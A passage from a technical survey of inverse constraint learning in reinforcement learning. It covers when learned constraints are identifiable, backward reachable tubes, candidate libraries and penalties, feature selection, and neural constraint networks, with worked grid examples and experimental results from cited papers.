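is orthogonal to all the differences, where $\eta$ assigns any number to each state and $s'$ is the next state. Adding such a vector to a reward is called potential shaping. These vectors fill $S$ dimensions, one of which belongs to the all-ones vector. Knowing the threshold removes one dimension and leaves $S-1$.

For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. One cost function assigns 0.9 to every move that ends in a certain room, and another assigns 1 to every move that begins there. If the agent starts elsewhere, the discounted totals are always equal, because the larger cost comes one step later. The two functions permit the same policies, so they are equivalent whatever reward the expert pursues.

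The experts can therefore reveal the boundary between safe and unsafe policies, but not which of these cost functions produced it. If every state is reachable, finding the boundary takes $S(A-1)$ saturating experts, or 567 on the grid instead of the lemma's 648. The experts must also be more varied than the lemma requires, because its rule against mixtures allows any number of points on a circle, which together span only a plane.

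The lemma's interior condition also excludes every expert under a hard constraint, because such an expert spends no time on forbidden pairs. Under a soft constraint, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's optimality conditions imply that an expert who maximises only reward and saturates the constraint can be in the interior only if the reward is a positive multiple of the cost plus a shaping term. An expert with entropy regularisation always stays in the interior, so the condition suits such experts better.

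### States from which failure is unavoidable

Hard constraints can also be equivalent under every possible reward. For example, suppose a car is approaching a wall at a speed between 0 and 5 cells per step. Braking reduces the speed by one before each move, so from speed 5 the car travels $4+3+2+1 = 10$ cells before it stops, and with fewer than 10 free cells ahead it will crash whatever it does. Across all speeds, a crash is unavoidable from 20 combinations of speed and distance.

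A careful driver avoids these 20 states whether or not the constraint forbids them, so the learner can't tell whether it forbids only the crash or also some of the states that make a crash unavoidable. That leaves $2^{20}$ equivalent candidates, or about a million. If braking reduced the speed by two at each step, there would be only seven such states and 128 candidates.

In control theory, the crash states are called the failure set. The backward reachable tube consists of the failure set and all the states from which failure is unavoidable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that avoiding the failure set and avoiding the tube lead to the same optimal policies. A policy that enters the tube will fail, and one that stays out never fails, because the tube contains the failure set. The same argument covers any set that contains the failure set and lies within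 the tube. It assumes that disturbances such as wind are as bad as they can be. In calmer conditions, an expert might enter the tube and still recover.

The paper also proves which of these equivalent sets an ideal version of Kim and colleagues' method would select. The learner begins with no constraint and uses entropy regularisation, so it visits every state. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The method then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's, and the best possible classifier gives state $s$ the score

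$$\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

This is infinite inside the tube and finite outside it, so the learned forbidden set is the whole tube. The proof requires an exact solver, a class that contains every function of the state, and demonstrations, possibly from several tasks, that together cover all the safe states. Scobee and Sastry's method does something similar by design in deterministic environments. It repeatedly forbids moves into states that have no permitted action, until no such moves are left.

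In the paper's experiments, two versions of a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. One could turn about twice as fast as the other and vary its speed over about twice the range. From around 200 demonstrations per version, the learner inferred constraints that resembled the two tubes, which a separate solver had computed from the true obstacle. Gaps in the demonstrations caused some errors. For the more agile car, the tube was hardly larger than the obstacle, which may be why earlier work with agile systems seemed to recover the failure set itself.

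A tube learned from one vehicle may be wrong for another. If the car with strong brakes used the tube of the car with weak brakes, it would avoid 13 states from which it could still stop. The paper predicts a similar loss when a less agile vehicle uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile one, but its own assumptions rule this out. The less agile vehicle has a larger tube, which contains the learned one. From any state outside its own tube, the vehicle can stay outside that tube permanently, and therefore outside the learned tube too. Avoiding the learned tube therefore doesn't exclude any state the vehicle could safely use.

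The paper suggests collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that lie in all of their tubes. If the tubes are nested, as they are for the two cars, this leaves the smallest tube, so the result is only as close to the failure set as the most agile vehicle's tube.

For some purposes, the tube is more useful to learn. A safety filter, for example, overrides a controller when its next action would be dangerous, so it must detect where failure becomes unavoidable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned constraint to label states as safe or unsafe, then trains a filter on those labels. In simulation, a car with this filter collided in 1.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for a filter trained on the true labels. With a small drone,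 the learned labels were a much poorer substitute, and the figures were 17.1 and 1.5 per cent. In another test, the learned constraint also marked areas far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the demonstrations had stayed close to it.

### Does exact recovery matter?

Kim and colleagues call identifiability too strong a goal because it requires the learner to know the constraint's value everywhere, including places it would have no reason to visit in any task. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, candidates that were equivalent on the demonstrated tasks will mostly be equivalent on the new ones, so it matters little which one the learner picks.

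Recovering the true constraint matters when the task or environment differs from the demonstrated one. Chou and colleagues want constraints that hold whatever the task, such as keeping a car away from the scene of an accident. Changes to the environment are even harder to allow for. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, for a broad class of regularised experts, that a learned reward transfers to all slightly different dynamics and to every threshold only if the learner has recovered the true reward up to a constant. The learner can never do so if there is more than one state and every reward is a candidate.

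The theorem is about rewards, but costs have the same problem. Suppose one cost penalises a move that ends in a forbidden room, and another penalises being in that room. The two are equivalent until someone moves a door so that the move ends in the corridor instead. After that, only the first cost penalises the move.

A smaller class can remove this ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If no nonzero sum of this kind is also a combination of shaping terms and the known constraint costs, the learner can recover the reward exactly. A similar restriction on the 9-by-9 grid is to let the cost depend on the cell but not on the move. The only shaping terms that fit this restriction are constants, and a known threshold excludes those. The learner then has 81 unknown numbers instead of 648, and shaping no longer makes different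 costs look the same.

A learner can also leave the choice between candidates open. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) count a state as safe only if every remaining candidate permits it, unsafe only if every one forbids it, and "unsure" otherwise. To check whether a state is safe, their method looks for a candidate that forbids it and still fits the demonstrations. If there is none, the state is safe. Under this rule, the 5-by-5 grid has 17 safe cells, six unsafe ones and two unsure.

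Adding candidates to the class can make a settled state uncertain, but not the reverse. After the walks along the bottom row of the larger grid, an agent that treats uncertain cells as forbidden has no route across the top row, even if it knows that exactly one cell is forbidden.

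## How can a large set of candidates be narrowed before or during learning?

A learner that starts with fewer candidates can determine the status of more cells from the same demonstrations. It can narrow the set by choosing from a library of plausible constraints, penalising complicated ones, assuming the constraint has a particular shape, or ignoring features that don't affect it. Each method reduces the data needed but may exclude the true constraint.

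### Libraries and penalties

The most direct method is to write the list by hand, using knowledge of the problem. Scobee and Sastry suggest a library of plausible or common constraints. They cite McPherson and colleagues, who in 2018 built one by calculating a family of likely unsafe regions. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) describes a similar 2017 method that picks constraints from a catalogue of templates so that a robot can reproduce the demonstrations.

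With a library of 20 entries and a separation of 0.1, the elimination formula gives 60 demonstrations, compared with 592 when the candidates are all possible sets of cells on the grid. A library also stops the learner from forbidding everything it hasn't seen, unless that ban is one of the entries. But maximum likelihood still favours strict entries, so if the library contains discs of several sizes around an obstacle, the learner will choose the largest one that no demonstration enters.

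A penalty keeps every set in the class but makes large sets harder to accept. Scobee and Sastry propose measuring size by the number of elementary bans, each on a single state, action or feature. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per ban, the learner looks for the constraint $C$ that maximises

$$\ln P(\text{demonstrations} \mid C) - \lambda\,|C|.$$

If a ban removes a share $m$ of the model's probability, the learner accepts it after about $\lambda/(-\ln(1-m))$ demonstrations that all comply with it, according to the earlier likelihood calculation.

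The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each cell is forbidden independently with some small probability. If that probability is 1/81, $\lambda$ is 4.4. In the elimination formula, the logarithm of one over the true constraint's prior probability replaces $\ln|F|$. This logarithm is 5.4 if the true constraint forbids one cell and 176 if it forbids 40 of the 81, compared with 56.1 for any constraint when all sets are equally likely. The prior therefore saves data only if the true constraint forbids at most 12 cells.

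Scobee and Sastry did not test the penalty, because the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially with the number of candidate constraints. On their grid, a constraint can forbid any one of 81 cells, eight moves or two kinds of marked ground, so there are 91 candidates and $2^{91}$ combinations.

### Adding one ban at a time

Their algorithm avoids that search by using the 91 elementary bans as building blocks. It starts with no bans and repeats four steps:

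1. Calculate how an imperfect expert would behave under the current bans.
2. For each remaining ban, calculate the share of that expert's trajectories that would break it at least once.
3. Set aside every ban that a demonstration breaks, and choose the one with the largest share from the rest.
4. Add this ban if it reduces the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model by more than a threshold. Otherwise, stop.

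One pass through the time steps gives all the shares. The usual calculation counts total visits to each cell, so Scobee and Sastry modified it to count each trajectory at most once per cell.

The method uses KL divergence rather than likelihood because the likelihood of a set of demonstrations depends on how many there are. A threshold of $d$ on the divergence is equivalent to a penalty of $\lambda = dN$, which grows with the number of demonstrations $N$. With a fixed penalty, the method would add any true ban with $m$ above zero once $N$ was large enough, but with this threshold it never adds the weak ones.

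The algorithm also comes with a guarantee, which compares its first $i$ bans with the best possible choice of $i$ bans that fit the demonstrations. Let $B$ be the share of unconstrained behaviour that the best choice would remove, and $G_j$ the share that the algorithm has removed after $j$ steps. Together, the best $i$ bans would remove at least $B - G_j$ of what is left, so at least one of them would remove $(B-G_j)/i$ or more. The algorithm picks the ban that removes the most, so each step reduces its shortfall to at most $(i-1)/i$ of what it was. After $i$ steps,

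$$G_i \ge \left(1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i\right) B.$$

The factor is 1 for one ban, 0.75 for two and 0.70 for three, and it never falls below 0.63.

This guarantees how much behaviour the bans remove, but not that they are true. Suppose two true bans each remove a separate 40 per cent of unconstrained behaviour. A false ban removes half of what each true ban removes, plus permitted behaviour that makes up 1 per cent of the total. It removes 41 per cent in all, so the algorithm picks it first and never withdraws it, even after adding both true bans. Permitted behaviour is only 20 per cent of the total, so each demonstration has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the false ban. The chance that it remains unexposed is 36 per cent after 20 demonstrations and less than 1 per cent after 100.

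In the main grid experiment, the algorithm added feature, action and state constraints in that order, and all of them matched true constraints. It added false constraints more often when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations, especially fewer than ten.

A short calculation explains both trends. To pass a threshold of $d$, a ban must remove at least a share $1 - e^{-d}$ of the model's probability. If the ban is false but the model is otherwise right, all $N$ demonstrations comply with it by chance with probability at most $e^{-dN}$. For $d = 0.1$, this bound is 37 per cent with ten demonstrations and 0.005 per cent with 100. For $d = 0.01$, it is 90 per cent and 37 per cent respectively. By the union bound over 91 bans, about 75 demonstrations are enough to avoid every false ban with 95 per cent confidence at the higher threshold, and about 750 at the lower one.

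Scobee and Sastry's study of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle involved the same trade-off. They first learned the reward from walks across the empty floor, and considered only bans on individual squares. A lower threshold might have caught the obstacle squares that the algorithm missed, but it might also have added to the three false bans. If each volunteer supplied one path, a free square just above the threshold had about a 20 per cent chance of not being crossed by any of them.

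### Assuming a shape

Real constraints often consist of a few simple regions or limits, which a learner can describe with a few numbers. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson assume the safe or forbidden set is a box, a union of boxes or another region with flat sides. They adapt the earlier integer program, which had one variable per cell, to search for the shape's parameters instead.

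If the forbidden states are assumed to form a particular shape, a learner can draw conclusions about states that no trajectory visits. For example, suppose the forbidden set on the 9-by-9 grid is a single rectangle. If two opposite corners of a 3-by-3 block are forbidden, the other seven cells in the block must be forbidden too. The assumption also limits the candidates to the grid's 2,025 rectangles, so the natural logarithm of the class size is only about 7.6.

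The results below for the arm, the drone and the block are for states that the method could classify with certainty as safe or forbidden. The result for the U-shaped area is for a single set of boxes that fits the data, because the method could not identify every forbidden state in that area with certainty.

| Constraint | Assumed shape | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and tilt of a robot arm's hand | Box with 12 limits | 7 optimal | All settled states correct |
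| The same, with a person guiding the arm in virtual reality | Box with 12 limits | 5 imperfect | Forbidden set slightly too large |
| Rotation speeds of a drone | Box with 6 limits | 2 | Exact recovery |
| Position of a block that a robot pushes | Box with 4 limits | 2 | All settled states correct |
| U-shaped area on a floor | Unknown number of boxes | 6 | Fitted set of three boxes matches the true area |

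By comparison, the earlier formula for learning a box from permitted behaviour gives 658 demonstrations for six features, at 90 per cent coverage and 95 per cent confidence. It assumes randomly chosen behaviour and uses no information about rewards. Chou, Ozay and Berenson chose demonstrations that were informative about the constraint, and simulated many better trajectories for each one. For the U-shaped area, this expanded the six demonstrations into a data set of 7,800 trajectories.

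One demonstration can be enough to identify straight boundaries. In $n$ dimensions, $n$ independent states at which the expert touches a straight boundary determine it. Papadimitriou and Li show that the learner can then recover the boundaries exactly if it knows how many there are and which states touch each one.

If the number of constraints is unknown, Papadimitriou and Li's algorithm adds them one at a time. At each step it adds the constraint that brings the demonstrations closest to satisfying the mathematical conditions for optimal behaviour, and it stops when another would hardly improve the fit. In a test with two true constraints, they stopped it after two because the fit had levelled off. With ten demonstrations, it identified much more of the safe region than an earlier method that fitted rectangles around the trajectories, and it wrongly marked about as much of the unsafe region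 as safe. With a single noisy demonstration, it sometimes put a constraint in the wrong place.

Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025), in *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations*, accurately learned flat-sided obstacles from 100 noisy demonstrations, all runs of the same plan with different random disturbances. The repetition makes it easier to infer what the expert intended, but doesn't reveal new parts of the constraint.

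### Selecting features

A cost function with a simple form can still take a lot of data to identify if it has many features. For weighted sums of known features, the earlier covering bound gives about 495,000 tasks for 121 features and 19,000 for four.

In *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, Gaurav (2025) trained neural networks to represent the constraints on two simulated walking robots, using every state and action feature as input (24 for HalfCheetah and 121 for Ant). The true constraint depended on only one feature, a position coordinate $z$ that had to stay at or above $-1$, but the learned constraint showed no clear step at $-1$. Gaurav attributes this to overfitting, because a fixed number of demonstrations covers less of the input space as features are added.

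Gaurav also measured how far the learned policies' visits to states and actions differed from the expert's. The difference was lower with only $z$ than with all the features, at 3.43 versus 5.20 for HalfCheetah and 2.49 versus 2.95 for Ant. He concludes that the networks with all the features had not found an equivalent constraint. This evidence is weak because both improvements are smaller than their combined standard errors.

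To select features, he compares the expert's behaviour with that of an agent trained on the same reward without the constraint. A feature that matters to the constraint should have a different distribution in the two sets of data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{expert}}(x) - F_{\text{agent}}(x)|.$$

With 1,000 state-action pairs in each set, a gap above 0.073 is significant at the 1 per cent level. That threshold assumes the pairs are independent, so it may be too low when they are successive steps of the same trajectory.

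The simpler version of the method ranks all the features by this gap. The other version learns a constraint from the feature with the largest gap, trains a new agent under that constraint and compares again, repeating these steps until no remaining gap is significant. Retraining helps with redundant features because once the agent obeys a constraint on one feature, the gap for a copy of that feature shrinks. When Gaurav added a duplicate of the cart's position to a pole-balancing task, the simpler version typically ranked the copy second, right after the original, while the repeated version ranked it fourth.

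| Task | Features | Relevant | Selected | Relevant features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pole balancing | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Highway driving, simplified | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Highway driving | 16 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Ant | 121 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The repeated version found every relevant feature in all six tasks, but it also selected extra features in every task except the grid. Each row is from a single run. For Ant, $z$ was the last of the four features selected. In five other runs, it was selected between fifth and seventh, so stopping after four features would have missed it each time.

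On the simplified highway task, both versions of Gaurav's method ranked the three relevant features first, while each of four standard techniques for selecting features in classification ranked at least one irrelevant feature above a relevant one. But his method tests features one at a time, so it can miss a constraint that depends on a combination. For example, if a constraint forbids every dark square of a chessboard, an expert who uses the light squares evenly spends equal time in every row and every column. An unconstrained agent that uses the whole board evenly does too, so comparing the two by row alone or by column alone shows no difference.

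### When the true constraint is left out

Chou, Ozay and Berenson prove that a learner that allows more boxes than necessary is still correct about every state it settles, although it may settle fewer. They also prove that a learner that allows too few can be wrong about states it has settled. In the earlier example of a 3-by-3 block, if only two opposite corners are forbidden, a learner that assumes a single rectangle will also forbid the seven permitted cells. Data alone can't guarantee that the learner has allowed enough boxes, because part of the constraint may not have affected any demonstration.

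The total error has two parts. Let $R(c)$ be the number of cells that candidate $c$ labels wrongly, and let $\hat c$ be the candidate that the learner chooses from the class $F$. Then

$$R(\hat c) = \underbrace{\min_{c \in F} R(c)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat c) - \min_{c \in F} R(c)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Approximation error is the error of the best candidate in the class, so more data can't reduce it. Estimation error is the additional error from not having found that candidate, and it usually shrinks with more data. A smaller class tends to reduce estimation error but can increase approximation error.

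For example, a learner might divide the 9-by-9 grid into nine 3-by-3 blocks and assume that each block is either entirely permitted or entirely forbidden. This reduces the class from $2^{81}$ candidates to 512. The true constraint forbids the nine cells of the middle-left block and the three cells in the adjacent column of the centre block. The best of the 512 candidates forbids only the middle-left block, so it wrongly permits the other three cells.

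Suppose each demonstration shows the expert in one of the 69 permitted cells, chosen at random. One learner allows a whole block of cells as soon as it sees the expert in any of them. Another treats cells separately and has zero approximation error, but it allows only the cells the expert has visited, so after $N$ visits it wrongly forbids $69(68/69)^N$ cells on average.

| Visits | Blocks: approximation error | Blocks: estimation error | Blocks: total | Separate cells: total |
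|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 59.6 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 16.0 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

The learner that uses blocks makes fewer errors until about 215 visits. However, its three remaining errors are forbidden cells that it permits, whereas the other learner only errs by forbidding safe cells. More data of this kind will not correct the mistake, because each time the expert enters the centre block, the visit appears to confirm that the whole block is safe. After 500 visits, this has happened about 43 times.

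If the reward is known, a demonstration can reveal that the true constraint lies outside the candidate class. Suppose the expert has to cross the grid from top to bottom and steps aside to avoid the forbidden column in the centre block, even though a shorter path lies entirely in permitted blocks. No candidate can explain that detour. Chou, Ozay and Berenson use such contradictions to decide when to add a box. One of their tests used a diagonal shape that no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly. The learner needed three boxes to fit one demonstration, five to fit two, and six to fit three or four.

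This check is less reliable with imperfect experts, because a contradiction may mean either that the class is too small or that the expert made a mistake. To handle such experts, Chou, Ozay and Berenson let the program leave some of the better trajectories unexplained, but minimise how many. Wrong assumptions about the expert can also mislead a learner whose class does contain the true constraint. When Chiu and colleagues gave noisy demonstrations to an earlier method designed for noise-free ones, it put the obstacle's boundaries in the wrong place.

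## What happens when the constraint is a neural network with more parameters than data?

When the constraint's shape is unknown, a learner can represent it with a neural network that scores how forbidden each state-action pair is. A large enough network can approximate almost any boundary with little error. But it can also fit a vast number of wrong constraints, and the earlier bounds suggest that choosing between them takes far more data than anyone collects. Even so, such networks often produce policies that behave much like the expert after a few dozen demonstrations, though they recover the constraint itself much less reliably.

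### Why counting parameters doesn't help

The table compares three constraint networks with the data used to train them. The two from 2020 come from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and the one from 2026 comes from Zhang, Chou and Chiu. The last column gives the number of independent labelled examples that the earlier VC bound requires for an error of 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation assumes that the VC dimension equals the number of weights, a rough estimate that is probably too low for the deeper networks.

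| Simulated robot | Weights | Demonstrations | Steps in total | Examples required by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (2020) | 521 | 10 | 10,000 | 105,000 |
| Ant (2020) | 6,561 | 45 | 22,500 | 1.3 million |
| Ant (2026) | about 73,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 15 million |

Whether a network has more parameters than data depends on what counts as data. The HalfCheetah network has fewer weights than steps, but successive steps of one run are so alike that the number of independent examples may be closer to ten. Even if every step counts, the bound requires between 10 and 300 times as much data as the researchers had. At the actual sample sizes, its upper limit on the probability of failure is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

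Counting functions instead of weights is equally unhelpful. If each of the 73,000 weights is a 32-bit number, the class is finite and Lemma 3.3 applies, but its bound is more than 300 million tasks.

These bounds are so large because they have to hold for every network in the class, including those that memorise the data. If a network can fit any labels for its training examples, even random ones, a good fit is no evidence that it will be accurate on new examples.

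Learning is harder when the data come from an expert who obeys the constraint, because every example is permitted. Learnability then depends on the VC dimension of the intersection closure. A network with a handful of units can forbid just a tiny region around any one point, so this dimension is infinite, as it is for forbidden rectangles. Even a small network therefore isn't learnable from permitted examples alone, and any guarantee has to rely on something else, such as the reward or the way the network is trained.

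### Norms, margins and the training method

For labelled data, the size of the weights can replace their number. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, the weight vector has length at most $B$ and the feature vector has length at most $R$. A positive score means forbidden and a negative one means permitted. An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero. For any fixed margin $\kappa$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such score has an error rate of at most

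$$\text{share of the } n \text{ examples with margin below } \kappa \;+\; \frac{2BR}{\kappa\sqrt{n}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The number of features doesn't appear in the bound. If $B$ and $R$ are both 1 and every training example has a margin of at least 0.5, about 2,700 examples guarantee an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whether there are ten features or ten million. Similar bounds for deep networks contain the product of all the layers' norms, which is often so large that the bound is again useless.

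Keeping the network's weight norm small doesn't make up for a lack of forbidden examples. If every example is permitted, a constant negative score fits them all with a good margin and almost no weight, so a learner that penalises large weights will classify everything as permitted. It also needs behaviour to contrast with the demonstrations, such as the higher-reward behaviour of an agent that ignores the constraint.

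The training method also narrows the choice among constraints that fit the data. Suppose a linear score has one weight for the position of a robot's body and another for the position of its front foot, and the two positions are equal throughout the data. The data then determine only the sum of the weights, say 1. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights equally at every step, so both end at one half, which gives the shortest weight vector that fits. If the true constraint depends only on the body's position, this solution is correct while the foot is level with the body but wrong when the foot reaches further ahead. Gradient descent therefore selects one of infinitely many solutions by its length, which has no particular connection with the true constraint.

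### What the theory proves for rewards

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, analyse a neural network that represents an unknown reward. It has $m$ hidden units and computes

$$\hat r(x;\theta) = \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^m b_j \max(0,\, \theta_j \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is a vector of length 1 that describes the state and action. Each $b_j$ is 1 or $-1$, chosen at random and then fixed, so training changes only the inner weights $\theta_j$.

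When $m$ is large, the network's output can change substantially while each unit changes very little, so the output is almost linear in the weights. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the training objective is concave in the weights up to an error of order $1/\sqrt m$. Any point where a concave function's slope is zero is a global maximum, so a method that climbs until the slope vanishes comes close to the best possible fit. Extra parameters therefore make the best fit easier to find.

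Their algorithm alternates small updates to the estimated value of each action, the policy and the reward. The reward changes more slowly so that the policy can adjust to it. With a wide enough network, the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of a solution after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ training steps, so halving $\varepsilon$ can multiply the computation by 256. The result doesn't establish how many demonstrations the learner needs.

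The proofs require that the effect of the starting state fades at a steady rate under any policy, and that the state-action vectors don't cluster near any plane through the origin. They also require a strong condition on the value estimates, which ensures that repeated updates converge to a single answer. The number of actions must be finite, and the remaining error disappears only as the network's width goes to infinity.

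A corollary does give a number of demonstrations. It says that the fitted reward explains the expert's behaviour almost as well as the true one, with a difference in expected log-likelihood of at most $\varepsilon$, if the number of trajectories is at least

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 m^2 (1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

This formula can't be right as stated. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 1,800 trajectories with 64 hidden units but only 0.07 of a trajectory with 10,000. The proof sketch applies Hoeffding's inequality to the fitted reward as if the learner had chosen it before seeing the data. A valid argument would have to cover every reward the learner might have chosen from the data, which requires the covering numbers or norms that the formula omits. Even a correct version would bound only the gap in likelihood, and rewards that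 differ by a shaping term can have the same likelihood.

Their experiments also measure behaviour. With one demonstration per robot, a reward network with two hidden layers of 64 units led to policies that earned 83 to 99.5 per cent of the expert's reward on four simulated robots. That network has more than 4,000 weights between its hidden layers alone.

The paper's proofs do not cover constraints. They assume bounded rewards, whereas a hard constraint acts like an infinite penalty, and a soft one adds a threshold that the policy must meet. The evidence on constraint networks in the rest of this section comes mostly from experiments.

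### The first constraint networks

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* extended Scobee and Sastry's likelihood method from grids to robots with continuous movements. For each state $s$ and action $a$, its network outputs a number $\zeta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. Training raises $\ln\zeta$ on the expert's steps and lowers it on the steps of an agent that maximises reward under the current constraint. The agent then adapts to the new constraint, and both steps repeat.

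A network tends to overfit limited demonstrations, so the paper adds a penalty of $\delta\,(1-\zeta)$ on the steps of both the expert and the agent, where $\delta$ is now its weight. The penalty is meant to favour the fewest prohibitions that explain the data.

A short calculation shows what such a penalty can and can't do. Suppose the network is flexible enough to set each state-action pair's value separately. Let $e$ be the share of the expert's steps on a pair and $l$ the agent's share. If training averages the penalty over the same steps as the likelihood, the slope of the objective in $\zeta$ is

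$$\frac{e-l}{\zeta} + \delta\,(e+l).$$

Without the penalty, training starts to forbid a pair as soon as the agent uses it more than the expert does. With $\delta = 0.5$, the paper's setting for HalfCheetah, and $\zeta$ close to 1, this happens only if the agent uses the pair more than three times as often. The penalty therefore protects actions the expert takes occasionally. But if the agent takes an action the expert never takes, $e$ is zero and the slope is negative for every $\delta$ below 1, so the penalty can't prevent the network from forbidding that action unless the network treats it like something the expert did.

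The HalfCheetah network had 20 hidden units and was trained on ten demonstrations, while the Ant network had two hidden layers of 40 units and was trained on 45. The paper reports only one network size per task, so any increase in size came with a different task and, for Ant, more data. Both robots learned to stay out of the forbidden region behind $x = -3$ while earning about as much reward as the expert.

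A rival method, adapted from imitation learning, matched the expert equally well on these tasks. The researchers then gave each method's Ant constraints to two new agents: an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Both agents reached expert-level performance with the original method's constraints. With the rival's constraints, they broke no rules but earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraint, apparently because those constraints forbade too much. This error had not shown up on the original task. For the point robot, the researchers retrained the constraint networks on two position coordinates, so that test involved a much simpler class of constraints.

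Liu and colleagues directly examined the learned constraints on four 7-by-7 grids. They compared four algorithms, including the 2020 method and a new one, variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL). VICRL learns a probability distribution for how permissible each action is, rather than a single score, and penalises distributions that differ too much from a prior.

Most algorithms learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but their constraints differed greatly from the true ones. The forbidden set was usually too large, even for the two methods that penalized its size. This is what the slope calculation predicts for cells that the expert never visits. The researchers gave every algorithm the same settings, with three hidden layers of 64 units in the robot and driving tests, so they compared training methods, not network sizes.

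On harder problems, the policies didn't always match either. VICRL's policies violated the true constraint in none of the HalfCheetah test runs and 2 per cent of the Ant runs, but in 39 per cent of the pole-balancing runs and 59 per cent of the swimming robot runs. In the highway tests, they broke the speed limit in 24 per cent of runs and drove closer than the minimum distance in 31 per cent. A method can therefore forbid too much in some places and too little in others.

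### One maze task or ten

Kim and colleagues recovered the speed cap and boundary line described earlier using constraints that were linear functions of a few hand-picked inputs. The only input was the robot's velocity for the speed cap and its position for the boundary line. Choosing the inputs by hand rules out most wrong explanations before any data are collected. Feature selection tries to do this automatically.

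The maze experiment used a deep network instead. A simulated Ant had to travel from one of two starting positions on the left to a cell in the rightmost column. It could pass through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1, which the learner never observed. Ten tasks covered different combinations of start and goal.

A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. The expert had no reason to enter those areas on the way to its one goal, so nothing in the demonstrations contradicted the walls. A network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

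The way the learner combined the tasks mattered as much as their number. Kim and colleagues also trained ten separate networks, one per task, but neither the average nor the maximum of their outputs gave a reasonable map. The maximum keeps every wall that any of the ten networks wrongly predicted, and the average keeps those that many of them share. A single network trained on the pooled data learns that an area unused in one task is a normal route in another.

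With all ten tasks, the policies matched the expert's reward and safety after one round of constraint learning, but the network needed more rounds to learn where the walls were. A researcher who watched only the policies might have stopped before the constraint was accurate. The policies were evaluated on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations, so the results don't show how well the learned walls would work for a new goal. The comparison varies the number of tasks, not the size of the network, so it doesn't show whether a smaller network would have learned fewer false walls.

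### Learning a penalty instead of a constraint

For a single task, Kim and colleagues look for a cost $c$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ that solve

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)\Big],$$

where $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This takes three nested searches. If the class contains every positive multiple of each of its members, however, $\lambda c$ is itself a candidate and the multiplier becomes redundant. What remains is inverse reinforcement learning, with a known part of the reward, $r$, and an unknown penalty. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) pursue this idea in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

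A network with an unrestricted linear output layer meets the condition, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles the output. A network with outputs limited to between 0 and 1 doesn't meet it, and neither does a class of forbidden sets. Where the simplification works, results about reward networks, like those of Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, might also apply to learned penalties. Those results would still be about behaviour on the demonstrated task, and Yue and colleagues showed that a penalty can fail on another task with larger rewards.

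The simplification fails when there are several tasks. Kim and colleagues give each task its own multiplier, since a soft constraint may need a heavy penalty on a task where violations earn much more reward and a light one elsewhere. With one penalty for all tasks, the agent may break the constraint on the first kind of task or be needlessly cautious on the others. This is why, they say, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled data isn't enough.

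### Simulated alternatives as extra evidence

A network can also learn from behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), a method by Zhang, Chou and Chiu, gets two kinds of evidence from each demonstration without running any unsafe behaviour.

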